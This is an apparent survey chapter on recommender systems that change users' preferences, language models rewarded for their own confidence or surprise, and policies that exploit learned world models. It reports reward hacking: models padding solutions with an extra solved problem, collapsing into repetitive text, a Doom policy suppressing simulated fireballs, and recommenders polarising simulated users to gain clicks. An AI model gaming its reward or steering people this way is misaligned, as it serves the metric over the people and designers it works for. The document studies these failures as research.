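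Krueger and colleagues could mostly prevent both failures by context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from the changes it has caused. Context swapping did not work well in their simulated news service. There, a recommender chose which type of article to put at the top and was scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. Seeing an article always increased a user's interest in that topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users who stayed more quickly. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. At the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, and less when accuracy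 was low. This suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before it can benefit from changing its audience.

A recommender can also give up clicks at first to get more later. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a service that recommends 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. The simulation assumes that seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a 75% chance. This assumption is a simplified version of findings from studies of polarisation on social media.

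Always showing this user left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. If ten right-wing articles were enough to raise the click rate on left-wing ones to 75%, showing those ten first and then 20 left-wing articles would get 1 + 15 = 16. The trained recommender used this kind of strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the episode finding out what a user liked, then mostly showed articles from the opposing side, even though they got few clicks. It did this with four of the five simulated users, all but the centrist. A system rewarded for accuracy could instead have kept showing the user articles they would probably ignore, because the expected squared error is 0.09 at a 10% click rate, compared with 0.24 at 40% and 0.19 at 75%.

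Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between whether tampering is learnable and whether a recommender exploits it. Tampering is learnable if a recommender can affect people's opinions and would gain by it. A recommender exploits tampering only if its policy differs from the one it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on opinions. They demonstrate both with simulated users, but the polarisation was built into the simulation.

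*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users who choose more consistently when they have certain tastes. Consistency peaks at two points in the range of tastes. Given one item worth 1 and another worth 0, a user at the lower peak picks the better item 73% of the time, and a user at the higher peak picks it 98% of the time. A recommender can therefore get more engagement by moving users toward tastes that make their choices more consistent, and so more predictable.

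Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender for immediate engagement and another for long-term engagement. They also trained versions with an added term for how much users would have valued the chosen items under their initial tastes, and under the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The table shows the scores on each measure.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial tastes | Value under tastes after random recommendations |
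|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, with added terms | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender moved users' tastes into one narrow region and got the most engagement, from items that the same users would at first have found worthless. The immediate recommender moved tastes in the same direction, but less far. The added terms reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30% and kept users' tastes much closer to what they would otherwise have been. The terms still worked when the recommender trained on a learned model of the users instead of the users themselves, which matters because a real platform couldn't observe tastes directly.

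Carroll and colleagues chose their set-up so that a recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they say nobody had measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, still finds a shortage of standard benchmarks and realistic datasets.

### What experiments with people show

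Russell's public statements have gone further than this evidence. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate committee in July, he attributed the claim that recommenders make people more predictable to "theoretical analysis and simulations", citing Carroll and colleagues. He based the link between extreme views and predictability on "common sense". He also said researchers could not run large-scale experiments to test the claim because social media companies were secretive and did not cooperate with them. In December, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) listed the same effect among the risks from existing systems, without these qualifications.

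A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubts that current ones do. Changing people's preferences is hard, and the gain may be much smaller than from showing them what they already like. The post also distinguishes changing someone's preferences from giving them new information. Someone who discovers a YouTube channel may predictably watch its next videos even though their preferences haven't changed.

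That distinction makes the human evidence hard to interpret. *Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service* (2018) followed 1,037 recent subscribers and found that the entropy of the topics they read about fell from 0.718 in early June to 0.619 in mid-July, so their reading became narrower and easier to predict. The study attributes this partly to recommendations, but it had no comparison group. New readers may settle into habits under any system, and there were also fewer articles in the topic groups by July. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) also points out that a recommender's feedback loop can narrow what it shows while the user's preferences stay the same.

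Randomised experiments provide the missing comparison group. In a Spotify experiment reported in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), some users received podcast recommendations based on their music listening, and others received podcasts popular with people of their age and background. The personalised recommendations increased podcast listening, made each person's listening less varied, and increased the differences in listening between people. Russell's argument predicts the narrowing within each person, but it could also be expected if the system simply found what each person liked.

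The largest experiment suggests that improving a recommender matches people better with titles they want. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared Netflix subscribers who had a frozen version of the recommender with others who received each improvement as it was released. The experiment covered more than 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. The improvements increased viewing and moved it away from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, conclude that the system became better at identifying what people wanted from limited data.

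This result is evidence against the idea that better recommenders push everyone towards the same few titles. It is weaker evidence against steering, because an audience can become more varied as a whole while each member becomes more predictable. Aridor and colleagues also interpret the result using an economic model that treats tastes as fixed, so the model cannot represent steering. A direct test would give both groups the same recommendations afterwards and check whether the people who had used the better system still chose more predictably.

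On Twitter, the interests of the system and its users diverged. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a randomised experiment that compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological one. The engagement ranking showed people more emotional and hostile content about their political opponents, and made them feel worse about those opponents. People did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Ranking by what people said they wanted reduced the hostile content but may have reinforced echo chambers. The experiment does not establish that people became more predictable.

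Researchers have not settled whether recommenders narrow people's views. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, call the evidence mixed and note that almost every paper seems to define these terms differently.

A recent experiment shows a recommender and its users changing each other's behaviour. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that ran a campaign of sleep reminders to reduce late-night use. Late-night use rose by 14.75% instead, and overall use by 2.18%. According to Luo, the campaign revealed a strong demand for the content it promoted, which ordinary use had not shown. The recommender learned from that response and changed what it distributed, which reinforced the change in people's behaviour without the recommender having to plan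 it. The effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended.

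## Language models rewarded by their own predictions, 2025 and 2026

A language model is a learned predictor of text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. To write, it draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again, so the same network is both the predictor and the policy.

Expected surprise is the entropy of what happens plus the divergence of the predictor's probabilities from the true ones. When a model predicts text it is about to write, its probabilities are the true ones, because it draws each token from them. The divergence is then zero, so a reward for surprise measures only entropy. Rewarding the model for surprising itself pushes it to write more randomly, and rewarding it for avoiding surprise pushes it to write more predictably. Neither reward depends directly on whether the text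 is true.

Researchers usually teach a model to reason by training it on problems with known answers and rewarding it when a program finds that its final answer is correct. Many tasks have no such answer key. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried rewarding a model for its own confidence instead. Models are often less confident about unfamiliar or difficult problems, so the researchers hoped that confidence could stand in for correctness.

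### Self-certainty as the only reward

Their method, Intuitor, measures confidence with a quantity called self-certainty. Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, p(j) the probability that the model gives to token j, and U the uniform distribution, which gives every token a probability of 1/V. The score at one position is

KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) Σ log [V · p(j)]

and the self-certainty of a whole solution is the average over its positions. The score is 0 when the model has no preference among tokens, and it grows as the model rules tokens out.

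The formula gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it mostly measures how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives one token a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each scores 2.08. A model that gives two tokens 0.4999 each and the other two 0.0001 each scores higher, at 3.57. Entropy ranks the first model as more certain, because its entropy is lower (0.17 versus 0.70).

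In training, the model writes seven solutions to each problem. Intuitor computes the self-certainty u of each and compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (u − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. This is standard GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), except that self-certainty replaces the check for a correct answer.

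Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The table compares the model's accuracy after training with each of the two rewards.

| Test | Before training | Rewarded for correct answers | Rewarded for self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
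| CRUXEval (working out what code returns) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |

Intuitor came close to ordinary training in mathematics without seeing an answer, and did better on code, which neither model had trained on. The advantage on code depended on the penalty for drifting, and without that penalty the LiveCodeBench score was 8.1%. The advantage also mostly disappeared with larger models. On LiveCodeBench, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 19.0% against 20.0% for ordinary training, and the 14-billion version scored 30.0% against 29.6%.

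### Direct optimisation and the group comparison

Self-certainty is a smooth function of the network's weights, so Zhao and colleagues could also raise it directly by using its negative as a loss. When they did, self-certainty rose quickly and accuracy improved at first, but then the model collapsed. The policy-gradient version remained stable over the same training.

The group comparison probably explains much of this. Direct optimisation can sharpen the model's predictions at every position, regardless of the text. In GRPO, the score only determines which of the model's own solutions to reinforce. If the model's confidence rose by the same amount on all seven solutions, the differences between their scores and the mean would not change, so a general increase in confidence brings no advantage.

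Other measures of confidence failed even with the group comparison. When the reward was negative entropy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model came to write the same character in reply to every prompt, a textual version of the dark room. When the reward was the log-probability of the whole solution, solutions became shorter and shorter, because an extra token can't raise the total. Averaging over tokens removed that incentive but let the model raise its score by padding solutions with predictable text.

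Padding can raise self-certainty too. In one experiment, a frozen copy of the original model computed the reward. After about 100 updates, the policy learned to append a second problem, already solved, to its answer. Solutions grew much longer and accuracy collapsed. If a 300-token solution averages 20 and the model adds 300 tokens that average 30, the score rises from 20 to 25. Zhao and colleagues describe this as exploitation, but the frozen copy may well have measured the predictability of the extra text correctly, in which case the reward formula is at fault.

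They report that the problem did not occur when the scorer was the current policy, and conclude that updating the scorer prevents reward hacking. Their results with larger models support a weaker conclusion. With the original settings and an updated scorer, the 7-billion-parameter model also went on to an unrelated problem after solving the one it was given, and did so more as training continued. They needed a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more solutions per problem to stabilise it.

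### Early gains and later losses

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested self-certainty and two entropy-based rewards on several models, again training on MATH. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that all three rewards reduce the policy's entropy. The table shows MATH500 accuracy with self-certainty as the reward.

| Model | Start | 20 steps | 40 steps | 80 steps |
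|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 49.6% |

Most of the models that improved did so for about 20 steps and then became worse than they were before training. The exception was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, which had already trained on a lot of mathematics. The last model, which had been instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests), only got worse.

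Zhang and colleagues examined what Qwen2.5-3B had gained on MATH500, where it had to put its final answer in a box. Before training, it gave 291 correct answers, 31 of them in the wrong format. After 20 steps, it gave 289, with only one in the wrong format. Its measured accuracy had improved although it solved no more problems. After 40 steps, the number of correct answers had fallen to 235. An instruction-tuned model already follows the format, which would explain why it had so little to gain.

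One problem, which asks for the remainder of a long polynomial, shows how a gain can turn into a loss. The correct remainder is −13x + 3. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found it, then kept checking and rewriting it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps with an entropy-based reward, it gave the correct answer and stopped. After 80 steps, it added 5, 7, −12, −8 and −5, got −5 instead of −13, and answered without checking. With the self-certainty reward, words such as "but", "wait" and "check" became 37% less frequent in the same model's solutions over 80 steps. A model is often unsure what comes next at such words, so a reward for confidence discourages them.

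On this account, the reward helps a model whose entropy is too high and harms one whose entropy is too low. To test this, Zhang and colleagues blended the weights of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version. The blends that started with an entropy of 0.49 or more improved clearly, while those at 0.44 or below gained little or nothing. But blending also changes how well a model follows the required format, so the test does not isolate the effect of entropy.

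### Confident and wrong

A year later, Lu, Yang and colleagues ran Intuitor on Qwen3-1.7B and found a more extreme decline (*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, 2026). Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while accuracy on MATH fell from 73.4% to zero.

They also constructed a simple model in which this has to happen. The model begins each solution with one of three tokens, B, C or W, and only C leads to a correct answer. The model is more certain of what follows some of these tokens than others, so starting with B adds 0 to the score, C adds 1 and W adds 2. If the starting probabilities are p₀ and d is the amount added, training produces

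p ∝ p₀ · exp(d · θ)

where θ keeps growing. The results are easy to calculate.

| θ | Probability of B | Probability of C (correct) | Probability of W | Average amount added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 2.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 1.71 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 1.95 |

At first the model nearly always starts with B, so it is more confident in correct solutions than in typical wrong ones, and rewarding confidence makes it more accurate. Later, a wrong start that was rare becomes the most common because it leads to even higher confidence. An early gain only requires confidence to correlate with correctness among the solutions the model usually writes, but a lasting gain requires the highest-confidence solution to be correct, and nothing in the reward ensures that. The construction omits the penalty for drifting from the original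 model, which would slow the change.

Two real solutions to a problem requiring the proper divisors of 284 show the same pattern. Near the peak of Intuitor's accuracy, the model listed the divisors correctly. At the end of training, it worked out that 284 divided by 2 is 142, left 142 off the list, and then repeatedly checked the incomplete list. The later solution had a self-certainty of 101.6, compared with 93.7 for the earlier, correct one.

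This reward is misspecified because the designers wanted to know whether the model was right, and its next-token probabilities show only how likely it is to write each token. The model computes those probabilities exactly, so there is no prediction error to correct.

### Selective Internal Feedback

Lu and colleagues tried to keep the early gains by changing how they compared solutions, because an average can hide a few very uncertain steps among many easy ones. When they based the reward on only the most certain tenth of the positions in each solution, accuracy rose fast and then fell steeply. The model kept more of its gain when they used only the least certain tenth, finishing at about 60% accuracy on the validation problems.

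Selective Internal Feedback sorts the positions in a solution from most to least certain and takes ten windows of 100 positions each, spread across the whole ranking. One solution beats another if its average is higher in at least eight windows. A solution earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others written for the same problem, and 0 otherwise. Solutions shorter than 550 tokens do not count, and the method skips a problem if every eligible solution earns the same reward. With eight solutions per problem, at most two can earn the reward.

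The table gives average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science tests. The scores for Intuitor and for training on correct answers come from the best checkpoint of each run, while those for Selective Internal Feedback come from the last checkpoint.

| Model | Before training | Intuitor | Selective Internal Feedback | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
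| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

The method beat Intuitor on all three models, despite the disadvantage of using the last checkpoint. It also beat training on correct answers on both Qwen models. It would be surprising if a model learned more from confidence than from correct answers, so the settings used for the correct-answer baseline may have contributed to this result.

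Training collapsed under a simpler rule that rewarded the two solutions with the highest average self-certainty, with no windows and no minimum length. Qwen3-1.7B reached 75.9% on MATH, then fell to 6.1% by the end of training. Randomly discarding up to 40% of the solutions did not prevent a collapse either. In a separate 40-step test, removing the windows lowered the score by only half a percentage point, even though that variant, with eight solutions, also rewards the two highest averages. The windows may therefore matter mainly in longer training. Lu and colleagues ran each of these MATH comparisons once and did not prove that their own method is stable. All the models were very small by the standards of 2026.

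### Paying a model to surprise itself

Training on correct answers has a problem of its own: the model often settles too early on one way of solving problems. In *CDE*, short for curiosity-driven exploration, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) responded with a bonus of the opposite sign. For a solution of T tokens it is the average surprise,

B = −(1/T) Σ log p(token)

If the model received this bonus without limit, it could earn it by writing nonsense. The noisy television would then be the model itself, which can produce unpredictable tokens whenever it likes. Dai and colleagues therefore cap the bonus relative to the reward r for the answer:

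total reward = r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap, and ω is a weight that shrinks during training. Suppose a wrong answer has a reward of −1, α and ω are 1, and κ is 3. If the answer's average surprise is 1.5, its total reward would be +0.5 without the cap but is −0.67 with it, so the answer is still penalized.

Averaged over everything the model might write, this bonus resembles a reward for entropy. But it also distinguishes between individual solutions, giving a correct one a larger reward if the model assigned it a low probability and a wrong one a larger penalty if the model assigned it a high probability.

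The bonus raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 48.2% to 50.6%. With a constant weight ω, the average was 48.2%, the same as without a bonus. The best schedule kept the weight high early in training and then cut it abruptly.

Dai and colleagues also found that early in ordinary training on correct answers, the model was more confident in its correct solutions than in its wrong ones. This gap gradually vanished with further training, but it persisted when they used the bonus. Intuitor's confidence reward depends on such a gap. Zhao and colleagues, who measured self-certainty in different models, still found a gap after training on correct answers, so it does not always disappear.

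Rewarding confidence and rewarding surprise both worked, partly because they addressed different problems. Confidence rewards helped mainly early in training, when base models spread their probabilities too widely. The surprise bonus kept the probabilities from becoming too concentrated, while a check on the answers maintained accuracy.

### Predicting what an action will bring

Besides writing solutions, an agent built on a language model opens files, calls tools or moves around a simulated house, and the environment returns text that the model did not write. The model can predict that text wrongly, so the divergence, which was zero for the model's own words, is no longer zero.

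*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), by researchers at Columbia University, Microsoft Research and Dartmouth College, trains the model to predict these answers before it trains on any task. The model first acts in the environment, and the researchers record what happens. It then receives the history and the recorded action, reasons about them, and writes a prediction ŝ′ of the next observation s′. An embedding model E, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar meanings lie close together, compares the two:

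r = 1 if 1 − cos(E(ŝ′), E(s′)) is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise

The researchers tested the method on ALFWorld, which consists of household tasks described in text, and on τ²-Bench, where an agent helps a simulated customer. Without any reward for completing tasks, the success rate rose from 13.0% to 32.6% on ALFWorld and from 31.9% to 38.8% on τ²-Bench. When the researchers added training on task success, the agents reached 87.9% and 43.7%, compared with 81.0% and 38.0% for training on task success alone. A control that rewarded only the correct output format reached 15.1% on ALFWorld, so most of the gain there came from learning to predict.

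Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Agent*, instead reward predictions while the agent is acting. After each action, the model predicts the next few observations, and a text-matching rule scores each prediction from 0 to 1. With nearer predictions counting for more, the scores add up to R_pre, and the reward for the action is

R = R_task · (1 + R_pre)

The reward multiplies the prediction score by the task score instead of adding them, so that an agent earns nothing for accurately predicting its own failure. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 90.9% of ALFWorld tasks, against 86.7% for the best competing method. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it reached 71.9%, against 65.0%. The full system also selects extra practice tasks that resemble the agent's past failures, so prediction accounts for only part of the improvement.

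### Choosing actions with easy outcomes

An agent rewarded for good predictions has a reason to prefer actions with predictable results only if the reward applies while it can still choose its actions. In Reinforcement World Model Learning, the actions are already recorded when the model predicts their results, so it cannot earn more reward by choosing different ones. After this training, invalid or unhelpful actions on ALFWorld fell from 59% to 39%, which would be unexpected if the agent were seeking predictable results.

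Easily predicted outcomes caused a different problem there. About 43% of the untrained model's actions on ALFWorld were invalid, and the environment presumably gives similar responses to many of them. The researchers removed most of the examples that a separate model predicted easily. Without this step, the success rate was 2.9%, far below that of the untrained model. When the actions were scripted and all valid, skipping this step did not cause a large drop.

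Role-Agent gives the agent a reason to choose outcomes that are easy to predict, because R_pre multiplies the reward for the action that produced them. Suppose the agent predicts one step ahead and the discount factor is 0.95. A direct route to success with a prediction score of 0.4 earns 1.4. A detour that delays success by five steps reduces the task reward to 0.77, but with a prediction score of 0.9 it earns 1.47. Wang and colleagues compare actions taken from the same state, so this part of the training would favour the detour. A perfect predictor would remove this preference where outcomes are certain, but the agent would still have a reason to avoid random outcomes, such as a customer's reply.

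The success rates cannot show whether this happens, because an agent that takes a predictable detour and then completes the task counts as successful. A direct test would train agents with and without R_pre and use an independent predictor to measure how predictable the results of their actions were. Simpler agents have shown a preference for predictable results. When Jarne Ornia and colleagues penalised agents for unpredictability, the agents went to a switch that stopped the moving obstacles around them.

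### Matching words or judging meaning

Both methods also need a way to decide whether a prediction was right. Role-Agent looks for the longest sequence of matching text. Persuasive wording cannot get a bad prediction past this rule, but the rule does not take meaning into account. Suppose the environment returns "the drawer contains a fork, a mug and a key". The prediction "the drawer contains a fork, a mug and a knife" matches nine of the ten words in order but is wrong about the key. The prediction "Inside are a key, a mug and a fork" matches only five, although it is right.

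A large language model used as a judge can recognise that two descriptions mean the same thing, but it can also accept a bad description. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* replaced the embedding model with a 235-billion-parameter judge, which sometimes rewarded predictions that exploited its flaws.

| How predictions were scored | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model, 0 or 1 | 32.6% | 38.8% |
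| Language-model judge, 0 or 1 | 14.5% | 31.3% |
| Language-model judge, any score from 0 to 1 | 3.6% | 33.7% |
| No training | 13.0% | 31.9% |

Partial scores badly hurt performance on ALFWorld but helped slightly on τ²-Bench, where the agent was a stronger model. Training the model to reproduce the exact wording of each observation, without reinforcement learning, did no better than the judge, with success rates of 2.8% on ALFWorld and 27.9% on τ²-Bench.

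An embedding model lies between these options because it tolerates paraphrase but gives no extra reward for text beyond the threshold. It is still a frozen network, and it may place "key" and "knife" close enough together to accept the wrong drawer. Word matching is more reasonable for the environments in Role-Agent, whose observations are short and follow templates, than for a conversation in which a customer can phrase the same complaint in many ways.

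## Why imperfect predictors can be exploited: observations from 2018, proofs in 2026

A policy has the most opportunity to exploit a learned predictor when the predictor supplies its whole environment. Training inside a world model takes only computing time and can't damage anything real. But the policy learns from whatever the world model produces, including events that could never happen in the actual environment.

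### Doom without fireballs

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy this way for a scenario from the game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player can move left, move right or stay still. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An average of 750 over 100 attempts counts as solving the task.

The experiment began with 10,000 recorded episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A recurrent network then learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player was about to die, from the current numbers, the action and its own memory of the episode. It outputs a probability distribution, so each step of the simulated game is a random draw. The policy had only 1,088 adjustable numbers, and an evolutionary algorithm used only the simulation to search for the values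 that kept the player alive longest.

In some episodes of early experiments, the policy's movements kept the simulated monsters from ever firing. If a fireball began to form, the policy's movements made it vanish. The policy also received the recurrent network's memory as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine. They say this made it easier for the policy to find movements that manipulated the simulation.

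Their remedy was to make the simulated game more random. A setting called the temperature controls how widely the random draws vary.

| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the trained policy was nearly perfect in the world model but did slightly worse in the real game than a random policy, which scores 210. At 0.10 the policy didn't need a trick, because the simulated monsters never fired. Almost any policy would have scored nearly perfectly, so the policy could learn nothing useful from training there. Higher temperatures added randomness, which brought the fireballs back and made tricks less reliable, but too much randomness made the simulation too hard to learn from. Scores also varied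 a lot between attempts (the standard deviation at 1.15 was 556), and the only way to find the best temperature was to test policies in the real game.

*AI Finds A Way* describes this case as a policy breaking the intended limits of its environment, rather than hacking its reward. It is an unusually clear example of exploitation because the designers did want the agent to survive, and the trick would not have worked in a perfect model of Doom.

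### Policies that steer towards missing data

In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) found the same problem in simulated robots that swim, hop and run. In each round of their baseline method, the robot collects real experience, a neural network learns from it to predict the next state, and the policy trains inside that network until its predicted return stops rising. In the swimming task, this training raised the predicted return while the real return fell.

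Kurutach and colleagues explain why it is not enough to test a network on held-back data, a standard precaution against fitting the training data too closely. The held-back data come from the same places as the training data, so they only measure the network's accuracy there. Policy training then moves the robot to other places, especially those where the network's errors make the policy look better than it is. Stopping early doesn't solve this either, because the same network is used to check whether the policy is still improving, and it tends to repeat its errors.

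The remedy was to train several networks on the same data, starting from different random weights. Each imagined step uses one of them, picked at random, so a trick that works in only one network soon fails. When the policy improves in fewer than 70% of the networks, training pauses to collect new data. Results improved as the number of networks rose from one to 20. The method matched approaches without a world model with about a hundredth of the real experience. Averaging the networks' predictions was less robust, perhaps because the average is itself a single predictor with consistent mistakes.

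They also tried stopping each round of training according to the policy's real performance. This worked less well than using the networks, because it was too cautious and left the robot with too little varied experience to train a good model. A limited amount of exploitation can therefore be useful when the world model is co-trained, because the policy goes where the model is wrong and the robot collects data that correct it. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber suggested doing this deliberately by rewarding the agent for the model's prediction error, an idea from 1991.

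### Short simulations and penalties for uncertainty

Giving the policy less time inside the model also limits exploitation. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) start each simulation from a state the agent has visited in the real environment and run it for only k steps. This leaves little time for errors to build up or for the policy to reach a region where the model is wrong.

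They also derived a guarantee. For a policy that itself collected the model's training data, it says

real return ≥ return in the model − 2γ · r_max · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here r_max is the largest reward for one step. The model's error ε is a total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment assign to any one event. With r_max = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the model may overstate the return by up to 1.8, when the maximum return is 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is useless because it allows an error of 198, when the maximum return is 100.

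Taken literally, Janner and colleagues' formula for short simulations recommends k = 0, which means never using the model, because it assumes that the model gets much worse as soon as the policy changes. They found that models with more training data deteriorated less. With the measured error in the formula, one simulated step is better than none whenever the model's error under the new policy is smaller than the change in the policy since it collected the data. In their experiments, short simulations combined with an ensemble were enough to prevent the policy from exploiting the model.

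Their agent could still collect new data. In offline reinforcement learning, it has only a fixed set of recordings, such as driving logs or hospital records, so nothing will correct the model's mistakes. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore train the policy on a reduced reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u(s, a) estimates the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty.

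The argument for this penalty compares the next state the model predicts at each imagined step with the one reality would produce. The policy would go on to earn a different real return from the two states. The discounted sum of these differences over the imagined steps is exactly the gap between the model's return and the real one. With rewards of at most r_max, each difference is at most r_max/(1 − γ) times the model's error on that step. So if u is never smaller than the true error and λ = γ · r_max/(1 − γ), the real return is at least as high as the return in the penalised model. A policy with a high return in the penalised model therefore also has a high real return.

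This guarantee can be very conservative. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, λ is 99, so an estimated error of 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.99, almost the maximum reward for a step.

It also depends on u, because nobody knows the true error. Yu and colleagues estimated it from the variance that their networks predicted. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that they tried only one measure, the largest amount of noise predicted by any network in the ensemble. That measure penalises random outcomes even when the model predicts their odds perfectly, as with a fair coin, and it can miss an unfamiliar place where every network is wrong but predicts little noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes disagreement between the networks as the typical measure in methods of this kind. Some curious agents are rewarded for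 the same disagreement because they can collect the missing data, while an offline agent is penalised for it because it can only avoid the places where data are missing.

MOReL, another method from 2020, stops a simulation once the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty is more flexible. Suppose a policy must take three steps with high model uncertainty to reach a region with low uncertainty, where it can earn a further reward of 10. If MOPO subtracts 0.5 for each of the three steps, the policy still gains 8.5. MOReL ends the simulation at the first step if the uncertainty there is above the threshold.

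Both methods make a world model less useful for its purpose, finding behaviour better than anything in the recordings. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance even when the recordings contain it. Researchers still use the approach where mistakes are expensive. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), for example, adapts the MOPO penalty to train policies for real robots.

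### Why almost any error can reverse a ranking

These remedies reduce exploitation without showing whether a good enough model could rule it out. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, from May 2026, proves that, under its strict definition, accuracy alone hardly ever can. Write J for a policy's value in the real environment and Ĵ for its value in the world model. The reversed ranking described in the first section is then, for some pair of policies P and Q,

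J(P) > J(Q) and Ĵ(Q) > Ĵ(P)

This definition of exploitability depends only on the order in which a world model ranks policies, whereas researchers usually measure such models by the size of their errors. A model that overestimates the value of every policy by 5 is not exploitable, because the order is unchanged.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. For example, a policy might have two adjustable probabilities, x and y. Near its current setting, raising x by 0.01 raises both the real value, J, and the value in the model, Ĵ, by 0.01, while raising y by 0.01 raises only Ĵ, by the same amount. Lowering x by 0.01 and raising y by 0.02 therefore lowers J by 0.01 and raises Ĵ by 0.01, so the old and new policies are a reversed pair. Training inside the model would favour this change.

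More generally, the gradient of J is the direction in which small changes raise the real value fastest, and Ĵ has its own gradient. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change raises one value and lowers the other. To avoid such a reversal, the gradients must point in the same direction for every policy in the region.

The paper shows that, with finitely many states and actions, if the gradients agree throughout even a small region of policies, the ranking of all policies must be the same in the model as in reality. This follows because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and a relationship between such functions that holds throughout a small region also holds everywhere else.

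The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains a region with room to vary in every direction. A world model is exploitable on such a set unless it ranks the policies exactly by their true values, it gives them all the same value, or their true values are all equal. The Doom model at a temperature of 0.10 came close to giving every policy the same value, which shows that a model can be useless without being exploitable in this sense.

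Considering only good policies does not help, because the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best one still contains such a region. The set of almost deterministic policies also contains one.

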